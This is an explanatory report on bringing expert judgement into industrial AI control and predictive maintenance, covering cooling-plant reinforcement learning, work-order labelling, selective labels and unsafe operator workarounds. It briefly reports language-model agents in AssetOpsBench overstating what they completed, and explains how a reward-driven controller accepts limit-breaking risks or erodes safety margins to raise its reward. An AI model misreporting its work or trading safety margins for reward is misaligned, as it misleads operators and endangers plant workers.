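Engineers can also turn an expert's judgement into a hard limit. The program removes every setpoint below 76 °C or above 86 °C from its list before it chooses one, so it can never send such a command. This limits only the command, and the liquid can still overshoot to 90 °C after a permitted setpoint of 86 °C. To limit the temperature itself, the program has to predict it, and errors in the prediction can let the liquid exceed the limit.

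A penalty is weaker still, because the AI will risk breaking a limit whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the AI loses 100 points whenever the liquid exceeds 90 °C, and a hotter setpoint saves steam worth 2 points but has a 1% chance of pushing the liquid above 90 °C. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, less than the saving, so the AI takes the risk. A penalty of 1,000 points would raise the expected loss to 10 points and stop it, unless the AI wrongly estimated the chance at 0.1%. Brandner and Lucia's programs learned the reactor's limits through such penalties, which is another reason not to treat their clean record as a guarantee.

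| How the judgement enters | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on good settings | A wrong belief loses its influence as trials accumulate | The search tries settings that the expert distrusts |
| Recipe with adjustable numbers | The steps follow the expert's plan | The program chooses a bad number for a good step |
| Hard limit on commands | No command falls outside the limit | The process leaves its safe range after a permitted command |
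| Limit on predicted results | The AI rejects actions that it predicts will break the limit | The prediction is wrong |
| Penalty | Nothing, though violations become less attractive | The AI accepts a risk because the benefit seems larger |

A plant can use several of these together, and none of them replaces an independent interlock.

### Cooling plants

Data-centre cooling is a well-documented case of AI working within limits that staff helped to set. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that Google's first system only made recommendations, that data-centre managers decided whether to follow them, and that the cooling systems used around 40% less energy. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators learned some useful practices from the system but found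 that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google then let the AI control the cooling directly.

The operators defined a list of safety constraints, and the AI checked its actions against the list before sending them. The local control system then checked each action against its own constraints. The AI also discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and operators could switch back to the older rule-based control at any time. Savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later.

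Gamble and Gao say that Google kept the AI within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability. The drop from 40% to 30% doesn't show how much the narrower range reduced savings, or what difference the managers' approval had made, because the two systems ran at different times and under different limits. Both figures are Google's own, and Gamble and Gao give no count of violations or overrides.

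*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later project, in two commercial buildings, in more detail. The team (a different one from the team that built HIL-SERL) worked with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, to control the chillers, pumps and cooling towers that supply cold water for air conditioning. They used their own experience and many discussions with Trane and the facility managers to draw up 59 limits on commands and 24 on measured results. For example, a chiller's temperature setpoint had to stay between 40 and 52 °F, and chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours.

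Every five minutes, the system went through these steps:

1. It generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed all 59 limits on commands.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited measurements over the next 15 minutes.
3. It discarded any combination that the networks predicted would break a limit. The more the networks disagreed, the wider the safety margin.
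4. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but less certain one.
5. The building's own control system checked the command and could change it.

The AI took control only after an operator flipped a switch. If it broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action, the old rule-based controller took back control, and Trane had to flip the switch to let the AI resume. Luo and colleagues had wanted to penalize violations of the measured limits but found it very hard to get specific values for the penalties, probably because few building managers have ever had to say how much electricity it is worth using to avoid one degree of discomfort.

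The AI and the old controller ran each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after each changeover and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the measured limits about as often as the old controller. Trane had already tuned the old controller for the project, which made it harder to beat.

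This comparison of energy use is fair, and it suggests that the savings did not come from ignoring the staff's limits. However, three months at each site is too short to measure rare failures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. Other companies have also used reinforcement learning in buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes a 15,000 m² building in Northern Europe where the project team interviewed facility managers about known problems before the AI took over in 2020.

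### Machine settings at ACG

The World Economic Forum's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations* (2026) includes a case from ACG, a Mumbai-based pharmaceutical firm. According to a Business Standard column about the report, one ACG facility makes more than 5,000 product variants on equipment over 60 years old. Operators used to set up the machines from experience, and their settings varied, which led to quality problems and delays. ACG trained models on more than two years of historical data to recommend starting settings. Operators now enter these settings and refine the models based on the results.

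This is the company's own account, and the column gives no figures for yield, quality or safety. The arrangement seems sensible if the historical data include results as well as settings. But if every operator enters the recommended settings, new records will show very little about the alternatives, which may become a problem later. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem in their buildings, where the old controller had hardly varied some of its actions. Their models learned to ignore those actions, and the team eventually trained only on data from the AI's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

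### When the expert's limit is wrong

The facility managers in the cooling project could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but listing every limit in advance, as formulas, was new to them. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. Some were so tight that both the AI and the old controller broke them. Others were in different units from the sensor readings.

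A limit that is too narrow mostly wastes money. Luo and colleagues found several such limits by comparing the AI's decisions with the old controller's. The old controller had taken actions that the AI would also have chosen but was not allowed to take, so the team and Trane relaxed those limits. The plant with the heated tank could check its own limits against its log. If experienced operators held the tank at 87 °C on 30 ordinary days last year without trouble, the engineers should ask them whether the upper limit of 86 °C is necessary.

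Limits can also be unsafe because they leave out a condition. The tank's range of 76 to 86 °C is fine for an ordinary batch but not for a thick one, which burns onto the coil at 86 °C. Engineers won't find this gap in the log, and the operator may not think to mention a setting she never uses. They are more likely to find it if they go through the range with her for one condition at a time, such as a thick batch, cold feed, low steam pressure or a stopped stirrer.

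Other limits go out of date. Suppose the temperature overshoots the setpoint by up to four degrees, and the probe may read two degrees low. At the highest permitted setpoint, the liquid can then reach 86 + 4 + 2 = 92 °C, three degrees below the interlock threshold. A technician then replaces the worn steam valve with one that lets more steam through, and the overshoot grows to eight degrees. With the same limit and the same AI code, the liquid can now reach 96 °C, which trips the interlock.

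Recalibrating a sensor can have a similar effect. In one of the buildings, the supply water was supposed to stay at or below 45 °F, but the chiller's sensor read two degrees higher than the supply sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading to 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy. But if a technician corrected the chiller's sensor overnight, the chiller would supply water at 47 °F, above the limit, until the AI adapted. And if the supply sensor was the faulty one, the AI was already letting the water get too warm while every reading looked acceptable.

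Engineers can test for these faults on a simulator before the AI takes control. They can hold the tank at each end of its permitted range while they simulate the worst feed, a probe that reads low and a valve that sticks. They can also check the limits against past conditions to find combinations that leave the AI with no permitted action.

Experts can also help to write a separate test for the model that predicts the results. Luo and colleagues used expert knowledge and plant data to collect a few dozen relationships that any good model should reproduce. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than one when demand is low, but less when demand is high. They then changed one setting at a time in the model and checked whether its predictions matched these relationships. Early versions had a low average error but failed badly on these tests, predicting no change when a setting changed.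 The team made the combined test score the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

None of these tests will catch a change that happens after the AI goes into service. A simple precaution is to record the reason for each limit beside the number. If the entry reads "86 °C, assumes the old steam valve", the technician who fits a new valve has a reason to call the engineers.

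## Maintenance records and technicians' judgement

A technician who replaces a valve or a bearing usually records the job in a work order, a short entry in the plant's maintenance software. Engineers can use years of these entries to train predictive maintenance systems, which warn of faults before a machine breaks down. But technicians write work orders for colleagues who already know the equipment, and only about the machines they worked on.

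### From a note to a training label

A technician might write "fd pmp noisy, brg rplcd, no leak fnd" about the pump that feeds the heated tank. Converting this note into something a model can use, such as "feed pump, bearing fault, 14 March", takes four steps.

The first is cleaning. Ordinary text software can change the meaning of such a note because it often deletes short, common words. A tutorial from the PHM Society (2023), an association for engineers who monitor equipment health, warns that this software may remove "not" and fail to connect "vlv" with "valve". If it removed "no" from the example, the pump would appear to have a leak. Engineers therefore keep the negations and build a list of the plant's own abbreviations.

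The next step is tagging, which picks out the component (bearing), the symptom (noise) and the action (replaced). Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, describes a rule-based system that does this for a rice-processing plant. It assigns a component a confidence of 0.75 based on the text alone, or 0.92 if the storeroom also issued that part for the job. It doesn't infer a root cause from the short description, so it leaves the cause of the feed pump's bearing fault blank.

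The third step links the label to the pump's sensor history. A fault can begin long before anyone writes about it, so engineers need to date the label carefully. In an example from *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry* (2021), the vibration from a bearing defect had grown for ten months before analysts wrote a work order. If engineers label those ten months "healthy", they train the model to treat early damage as normal. Other records can help confirm the fault. *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) counts a fault only if two of three sources agree: operator logs, controller fault codes and maintenance records. Experts review the unresolved cases.

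Finally, technicians who know the equipment check the labels. Raj's system shows them its least certain labels first, with the words each label is based on, and they confirm, correct or reject them. If a machine has had the same failure at least twice and most of the causes are unknown, the system suggests asking the technician who worked on it most often. Asking the technician is like a very short version of the interviews engineers hold with operators.

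Language models can help read work orders. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes using them to draft failure codes from an international standard and to suggest new codes when none of the existing ones fit. In Raj's test, a language model working alone identified 55.4% of failure types correctly, compared with 88.9% for rules. The model repeatedly relied on the label "preventive" when the work order described a worn-out part. Raj therefore keeps the rule's answer when the two disagree and moves the record up the review queue.

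That comparison favours the rules because the 400 work orders were synthetic and Raj wrote the rules' vocabulary alongside the program that generated them. He also tested only one language model, on a low reasoning setting. He expects lower accuracy on real records.

### What tagging tools measure

Adapting language software to engineering text in this way is called technical language processing. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, and their colleagues introduced the term. *Technical Language Processing* (Brundage, Sexton and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers usually design language tools for non-technical text, so industrial users lack good reasons to trust these tools.

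NIST's tagging tool, Nestor, reduces the work by having an expert tag words instead of whole work orders. It ranks words by a score that favours informative ones over those that appear everywhere, and suggests similar words to group together, such as "fault" and "failure". The expert marks each as a problem, a solution or an item, and the software applies the tags to every record.

In *Benchmarking for Keyword Extraction Methodologies in Maintenance Work Orders*, Sexton, Hodkiewicz and colleagues tested this approach on 5,485 work orders from five mining shovels. An expert spent 60 minutes tagging while the researchers tracked the share of words in each work order that had a tag. This share measures how much of the vocabulary the expert has covered, but not whether the labels are right. The researchers then used the tags to estimate the median time between failures and compared the estimates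 with those from 469 handwritten rules, which had taken at least a week longer to prepare.

| Part of the shovel | Rules | One tag | Several tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 9 days | 15 days | 9 days |
| Hydraulics | 8 days | 25 days | 9 days |
| Engine | 9 days | 10 days | 8 days |

The single tag "bucket" misses work orders that mention only a tooth or a pin. An expert who knows the machine can add those words, which makes the tag-based estimate agree with the rule-based one. But nobody had recorded the true failure times, so both methods could be wrong in the same way.

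*KPI Extraction from Maintenance Work Orders* (Lutz, Schäfermeier and colleagues, 2023) used a better standard for comparison. Experts labelled 3,896 work orders from 40 offshore wind turbines by hand, which took 231 hours and gave an average of 8.85 failures per turbine per year. Tagging with Nestor took 28 hours and gave 6.89, which is 22% lower. A program trained on the experts' labels gave 8.21. The time saving is somewhat overstated, because the experts also labelled components during their 231 hours.

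An estimate that is 22% too low may be good enough for ordering spare parts. Training data has to meet a stricter standard, because missed failures and false ones can cancel out, leaving the failure rate right but many individual labels wrong.

### Faults that nobody looked for

Even a perfectly labelled work order describes only what a technician found. Suppose a plant has 100 similar pumps. Technicians open the 20 that worry them and find faults in 12. Eight of the other 80 are also faulty, but nobody opens them.

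| | Opened | Unopened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Faulty pumps | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Faults in the records | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The records show a fault rate of 12%, but the true rate is 20%. If engineers label every unopened pump as healthy, eight of the labels are wrong. A model that flags exactly the 12 recorded faults gets a perfect score, although it misses 40% of the faulty pumps, and a model that finds one of the other eight loses points for a false alarm. Training on these labels therefore teaches the model which pumps technicians tend to open. Leaving out the unopened pumps doesn't solve the problem, because 12 of the 20 opened pumps were faulty, and a model trained only on those may expect a fault rate of 60%.

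Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail decisions, where nobody learns whether a person the judge detained would have returned to court. Medical researchers have a similar problem, called verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), it can arise when only selected patients receive the test that would settle whether they have the disease.

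The most direct remedy is to open some pumps at random. If technicians open 20 of the 80 neglected pumps, they can expect to find about two faults, which scales up to the correct total of eight. One sample of this size is unreliable, because technicians have about a 9% chance of finding no faults in it. Opening a sound pump also costs money and may damage it, so a plant might prefer to run a detailed vibration test on the random sample instead.

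Differences between technicians also provide information. If two technicians look after similar pumps and one opens more of them, her records will include some of the faults that her colleague did not find. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) sets out the mathematics for such cases. But if no technician opens quiet pumps, the records contain nothing about faults in those pumps. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) raises this objection to existing statistical corrections, which assume that every case had some chance of being inspected.

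### Sound parts and prevented failures

A replaced part may not have been faulty. Suppose technicians replace ten bearings after 12 months each, as the maintenance schedule requires, and find that only three are worn out. The bearings ran for 120 months in total, so counting all ten as failures gives one failure every 12 months, while counting only the worn ones gives one every 40 months. Reliability engineers treat the other seven as "censored", which means that they would have lasted longer than 12 months by an unknown amount.

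This correction requires somebody to examine the old part and write down its condition. That examination also helps with misdiagnosis. If a technician replaces a noisy bearing but the noise comes from a misaligned shaft, the technician still writes "brg rplcd" on the work order, and the model learns to classify that noise as a bearing fault.

Successful repairs create a different error, because they prevent the failures that the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 50 pumps vibrate strongly. Technicians repair 40 of them in time, and none of these breaks down. The other 10 aren't repaired, and 5 of them break down. In the records, only 5 of the 50 pumps broke down, so a model may put the risk at 10%, even though it was 50% for pumps that weren't repaired. If the plant relies on the model and stops repairing vibrating pumps, it will have many more breakdowns than the model predicted.

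Engineers can reduce this error by including the repair in the data and having the model predict what happens with and without it. They still have to account for how technicians choose which machines to repair. *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning* (2022) compares a standard neural network with a method that accounts for these choices. The standard network predicted well when machines were chosen for maintenance at random. As the choice became less random, its predictions got worse and its decisions more expensive, while the other method remained stable.

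### Turning a hunch into a forecast

A technician often suspects a fault before the sensors register one. If he only mentions it to a colleague, the plant can't use it as data or find out how often he is right. He could instead record it as a forecast with five parts:

- **Symptom:** the feed pump rumbles at start-up, more loudly than last week.
- **Suspected fault:** damage to the outer bearing.
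- **Confidence:** 70%.
- **Time horizon:** an inspection within 14 days will find the damage.
- **Inspection result:** blank until somebody opens the pump.

The forecast is about what an inspector will find, because a forecast of a breakdown can't be tested if someone repairs the pump first. The plant also has to define "damage" in advance, for example as visible pitting. Ideally, the inspector doesn't know the forecast, since an inspector who expects damage might look harder for it.

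A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

score = average of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 if the inspector finds the fault and 0 if he doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the bearing is damaged and 0.49 if it is sound. Lower scores are better, and a technician gets the best expected score by reporting the probability he believes. If he believes there is a 70% chance of damage and says so, his expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.30.

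The score means little without a comparison. In the earlier example, someone who knew the true fault rate and said "20%" for all 100 pumps would score 0.16. Saying "60%" for each of the 20 pumps that technicians chose to open would score 0.24. A technician who scores 0.20 on those 20 pumps therefore knows something about individual pumps, but the same score on a random sample would be worse than quoting the average. For the same reason, the plant must inspect some pumps that he considers healthy, because opening only the ones he is sure are faulty would give his record selective labels too.

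Engineers can train one model on the sensor data alone and another on the sensor data plus a technician's forecasts. If the second model predicts the results of later inspections better, the forecasts contain information that the first model didn't get from the sensors.

Brundage, Sharp and Pavel (2021), in *Qualifying Evaluations from Human Operators*, take a related approach by comparing observers' written descriptions with sensor readings and the known condition of a tool. Raj's system uses technicians' opinions more crudely. When it ranks possible causes, a technician's statement adds 2.0 points if someone has verified it and 1.2 if not, regardless of how often that technician has been right. A plant that had scored a few dozen forecasts per technician could start using those scores to set the weights.

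### Who may adjust the warnings

Someone also has to decide what to do when the AI's warnings are wrong. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes ten patterns for organising this work, based on two cases. In one, plant operators received warnings from a predictive maintenance system, and in the other, a pump manufacturer's service team monitored its customers' pumps. Seven patterns concern how AI fits into an organisation's work, and the other three, drawn mainly from earlier literature, treat it as a teammate, a tool or a sparring partner.

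The operators had to inspect the plant after every warning, though many warnings were false. They coped by collecting the warnings and deciding which were urgent. Managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to adjust the system, because they feared employees would change the warning thresholds to give themselves less work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. Herrmann's alternative lets the people who work on a machine make trial changes, which a team then reviews against past cases.

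The pump manufacturer used the AI in a way that required less trust in it. When the AI flagged unusual data, technicians and data analysts tried to work out why together. If they understood the reason, they added a rule to their ordinary monitoring software, where anyone could see why an alarm had gone off.

In the sparring-partner pattern, the technician decides how he would handle a problem before he sees the AI's proposal. This would fit well with recorded forecasts, because a technician who has already read the AI's answer can't provide independent evidence.

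Herrmann presents the patterns as possible variations and doesn't measure whether any of them reduces false alarms or breakdowns. His preference for bottom-up adjustment seems reasonable where warnings are often wrong, but the managers' worry about manipulation is also reasonable. Random inspections would help to test whether that worry is justified.

### Language models as maintenance assistants

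Several companies want language-model agents, programs in which a language model calls other software to complete a task, to do some of this analysis. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a project led by IBM, tested such agents on 141 tasks involving a data centre's cooling equipment. The data included 2.3 million sensor readings and about 4,200 work orders. In one task, the agent is asked to forecast a chiller's energy use from a week in which the chiller was switched off, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough data.

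The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it could choose each step as it went, but only 38% when it had to plan the steps in advance. Two smaller models each handled 18 of 22 questions about failure types, yet completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks. Patel and colleagues also found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. If such an agent closes work orders, the next model's training data could include repairs that never happened.

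These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Better-organised data also helps. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) put the same information into a database that links each machine to its sensors and events. GPT-4 then completed 82–83% of an earlier set of 139 tasks, up from 65%. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru were testing their own company's database, but the result suggests that many of the original failures came from trouble finding and counting records.

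### Downtime, cost and injuries

The clearest measured saving in these studies is in labelling time. Lutz and colleagues, for example, saved 203 hours with Nestor. Raj's system named the right cause in 23 of 28 synthetic cases, while choosing the most common cause in the raw records was right in 15. A better diagnosis should shorten repairs, but Raj didn't test this at a working plant. According to a NIST presentation, a lack of good data makes it hard to assess the effects of new maintenance technology.

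The World Economic Forum's report on human-machine collaboration describes faster training at Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment. According to the Business Standard column about the report, the company gave new technicians augmented-reality glasses that display manuals, live diagnostics and suggested solutions, and their time to mastery fell "from 18 to just nine". The column doesn't give a unit for these figures, define mastery, or report whether the technicians' repairs became more reliable or their work safer.

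Lutz and colleagues, Raj, and Patel and colleagues don't report injuries, and their results could mean fewer injuries or more. Earlier warnings may reduce maintenance injuries by sparing technicians some rushed emergency repairs. But if a system issues 50 warnings a month and 40 are false, technicians also visit 40 machines that didn't need them.

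## Local workarounds in the training data

Plant records include workarounds, usually unlabeled. A workaround may be dangerous, or it may keep a faulty machine safe. A model trained on the records can copy either kind and keep doing so after someone has fixed the fault.

### A probe that reads three degrees high

Suppose the heated tank's temperature probe has drifted and reads 3 °C too high. If the operators follow the procedure and set 80 °C, the controller holds the liquid at 77 °C. Batches start to thicken, and the operators find that setting 83 °C fixes the problem. They pass this on at shift change, and nobody reports the probe. A year of logs then shows experienced operators holding 83 °C and getting good product.

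Behavioural cloning, which copies operators' recorded choices, learns to propose 83. A program that learns from results proposes 83 too, because that setting had given the best product. Once a technician recalibrates the probe, 83 is no longer the best setting.

| | Setpoint | Probe reading | True temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official procedure, faulty probe | 80 °C | 80 °C | 77 °C |
| Operators' workaround, faulty probe | 83 °C | 83 °C | 80 °C |
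| AI, recalibrated probe | 83 °C | 83 °C | 83 °C |

The tank now runs three degrees too hot, but nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong, because the reading matches the setpoint and 83 °C is within the AI's permitted range of 76 to 86 °C. Thick batches are a bigger problem. The operators had been adding another three degrees for those, so the AI has learned to set 86 °C, which produced a true 83 °C before the recalibration. It now produces a true 86 °C, which burns a thick batch onto the coil, and the interlock does not act until 95 °C.

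Adding older records to the training data doesn't solve this. If half of the data comes from before the drift, when operators held 80, a model that minimises squared error will propose 81.5. That is too cold while the probe is faulty and too hot once it is recalibrated.

Engineers who know about the fault can subtract three degrees from every affected reading and setpoint, then retrain the model before it controls the recalibrated tank. But the technician's calibration record may show only how far off the probe was, not when the drift began, and after a year the operators may no longer think of 83 as a workaround.

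### Work as written and work as done

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2014) distinguishes work-as-imagined, other people's idea of a job, from work-as-done, how people actually do it. Designers, production planners and safety auditors all have to imagine work that somebody else does, and a written procedure records what its writers imagined. In *Learning from all operations* (2022), a presentation from the European air-traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Steven Shorrock describes such imagination as always inaccurate and incomplete. It is hard to prove that this is always true, but it is a sensible assumption for engineers who have never worked a night shift at the tank.

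Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains why people practically never follow instructions to the letter. Writers usually design an instruction for one task in isolation, while the operator has several tasks in progress and less time than the writers assumed. Civil servants can therefore go on strike by obeying all their rules. Operators also depart from the procedure because of faulty equipment, as with the probe, or because of local knowledge, as when an operator hears the stirrer labouring and adds heat before the procedure allows it.

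The error may also be in the written version. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, criticises analysts who assume that work-as-imagined is correct, because they then look only for deviations from it. At the tank, such an analyst would find operators breaking the 80 °C rule and might never check the probe.

### How departures become normal

Rasmussen pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially. Beyond the second, people have more work than they can bear. Beyond the third, performance is no longer acceptable, and a mistake may be irreversible. Managers push people away from financial failure, and people's own wish to save effort moves them away from overload. Both pressures move people towards the third boundary, where accidents happen. People constantly vary how they work, and the variations that save time or money tend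 to persist.

Backup safeguards can hide this drift. Suppose a technician must check the tank's probe against a reference thermometer every month. He skips the check in a busy month, and nothing happens, because the operators compensate and the interlock has its own temperature switch. He skips it again the next month. Meanwhile, another team postpones the interlock's test for the same reason. Neither team knows that the other has reduced the safety margin.

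Rasmussen argues that a wider margin may not help for long, because people adapt to it, and that safety campaigns work only while the pressure continues. He recommends showing people where the boundaries are and letting them practise coping near those boundaries. His evidence includes court reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. These support the idea that ordinary decisions can set the conditions for an accident over years, but they don't show how many workplaces drift without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, which confirms that the mechanism is coherent but isn't evidence about real plants.

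The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process at NASA, which she called the normalisation of deviance. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters. Each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. Rasmussen's account explains what pushes people towards the boundary, and Vaughan's helps to explain why they stop seeing the movement as a problem.

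Engineers training an AI might prefer the most recent logs as the most representative, but because of drift, those logs may also show the thinnest safety margins. If the reward covers steam use and product quality but not those margins, a learning program can increase its reward by reducing them further.

### Bypassed machine guards

The most extensive figures on workarounds that affect safety come from the German accident insurers, whose umbrella body is DGUV. For a 2006 report on metalworking firms, their researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from labour inspectors and safety specialists. Nobody counted the devices, but the respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of the protective devices on machines, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety specialists who worked inside the companies gave a lower estimate of just under a third. A typical bypass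 involves bridging the switch that stops a machine when someone opens its guard.

Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases of bypassing. More than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment doesn't explain the problem. The average bypass took about 12 minutes. Companies tolerated the bypass in almost 60% of cases and expected operators to do it in about 14%.

Many operators had a practical reason for bypassing guards. Among the machines whose guards people had bypassed for automatic running or setting up, some 30% to 40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, likewise say that certain operating modes cannot be carried out safely with the guard working, and add that guards often block the operator's view. Of the reasons the 940 respondents gave for bypassing,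 43% concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output.

Inspectors rated the danger from the bypasses at 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. The researchers attribute the difference to experience, since somebody who has worked at a bypassed machine a thousand times without injury comes to think that nothing will ever happen. The inspectors' ratings are also judgments rather than measurements of risk, but the 202 cases included 27 accidents and 13 near misses. The bypass may not have caused all of them.

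DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey of 839 volunteers, mostly safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that people had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines overall and 39.6% in wood and metal firms. The older survey asked about individual devices in metalworking firms, while the newer one asked about machines in many industries, so the results don't establish a decline.

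In the newer survey, 36.8% of respondents at firms where managers tolerated bypassing apparently knew of an accident it had caused, compared with 17.9% at other firms. Tolerance may well encourage bypassing, but small firms had more of both, so some of the difference may reflect their equipment and resources. EUROGIP's *GERMANY*, a news item on the survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards. This is probably a rough estimate, because the insurers' accident statistics didn't record whether someone had bypassed a guard, at least in 2006.

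A bypassed guard also produces false data. When its switch is bridged, the log records the guard as closed even if it is open and a technician has his hands in the machine. An AI that treats "guard closed" as "nobody inside" would then miss the technician when he is at risk of injury.

### The start-ups at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 other people. A crew restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed into a vent system, and the escaping liquid formed a vapour cloud that caught fire. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes the operators' habits in detail.

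The written procedure told operators to fill the tower until the level instrument read 50%, or about two metres, and to leave the outlet valve in automatic. But they often filled it higher and controlled the valve by hand, because the level swung sharply during start-up, and if it dropped too far, the loss of flow could damage a furnace. The instrument measured only the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower, so once the liquid rose above that, the operators had no ready way to tell how much was inside.

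Computer records covered 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one. The level went above the instrument's range in 15 of them. The high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours in total, compared with about five hours for the low-level alarm. This is consistent with operators worrying about the furnace and not knowing that overfilling was dangerous. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. Managers could have looked at these records at any time, but nobody investigated any of the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal.

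On the day of the explosion, the instrument showed the level falling to 2.4 metres when the liquid had reached 48 metres. Staff had reported the instrument as faulty, but supervisors had put off the repair until after the start-up. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the operator closed the outlet valve because of a misunderstanding about where to send the product. Besides the overfilling, CSB blames understaffing, fatigue, cost-cutting, an outdated vent system and the placing of trailers near the unit.

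An AI trained on the 18 earlier start-ups would probably have learned to overfill the tower. The level went out of range in 14 of them and none ended in an explosion, so training that scored each start-up by whether the unit started successfully would have done little to discourage the practice. The AI could not have determined from the level reading whether the tower held three metres of liquid or 48.

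BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* describes omitted start-up steps and "local practices" that operators used to control the pressure without understanding the possible consequences. BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented the disaster. This may be true, but the procedure didn't cover the level swings, and managers certified it as up to date every year. An AI trained to follow it exactly would have had no instructions for handling the swings.

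### When departing from procedure is safer

In Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss recalls a research project on automation in intensive care. Nurses sometimes gave patients medicine without a prescription, against hospital rules, because the need was urgent and no doctor was available. Experienced nurses did this with less dangerous drugs, for instance to continue a treatment the patient was already receiving. They judged that waiting was often riskier. An AI built from the hospital's rules might have blocked the medicine.

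This documented case of people breaking a rule to keep patients safe comes from a consultant's recollection, without data on what happened to the patients. It shows that breaking a rule can be a reasonable safety measure, but not how often. In the foreword to EUROCONTROL's *Systems Thinking for Safety*, Jean-Marc Flon, an air-traffic manager in Paris, argues more generally that rigid regulation destroys people's capacity to adapt, though he still wants clear lines between acceptable and unacceptable practice.

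The operators at Texas City were also experienced and were trying to protect the furnace, so experience and a protective purpose are not enough to make a workaround safe. One important difference is that the nurses knew which risk they were taking and limited it to certain drugs and patients, while the operators had no reliable measurement of the danger they were creating in the tower.

### Sorting the workarounds

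A plant needs to decide about each workaround separately. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. **Record the practice.** Write down what people do, why they do it and under which conditions.
2. **Find the defect.** Work out what the practice compensates for, such as a worn part, a wrong reading or a gap in the procedure.
3. **Review the hazard.** Ask what could go wrong now, what would change if somebody repaired the defect, and which other safeguards the practice relies on.
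4. **Choose a response.** Repair the cause, adopt the practice as an approved rule or exclude it from training. Some cases need more than one of these.
5. **Assign an owner and an expiry date.** Somebody has to check whether the decision still holds.

The results for the tank might look like this:

| Workaround | Defect | Response | Owner and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 83 °C | The probe reads 3 °C high | Recalibrate the probe, correct the old data and retrain | Instrument technician, on recalibration |
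| Jerk the steam valve open to 60% | The valve sticks at 40% | Repair the valve and exclude the steam bursts from training | Maintenance planner, in 30 days |
| Add three degrees when the stirrer labours on frosted feed | The procedure ignores cold feed | Test the practice and adopt it as a rule | Process engineer, after next winter |

Repairs have to happen in the right order. If the technician recalibrates the probe on Monday and the engineers retrain the AI on Friday, the tank runs too hot for four days. The plant can avoid this by not letting the AI control the tank until the retrained version is ready. A work order for the probe should therefore alert whoever owns the 83 °C entry.

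Some repairs give people a safe way to do the job. For machine guards, *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special control modes, such as one that runs the machine at a quarter of its normal speed and only while the operator holds down a control. An operator who can watch the work this way has less reason to bridge the switch.

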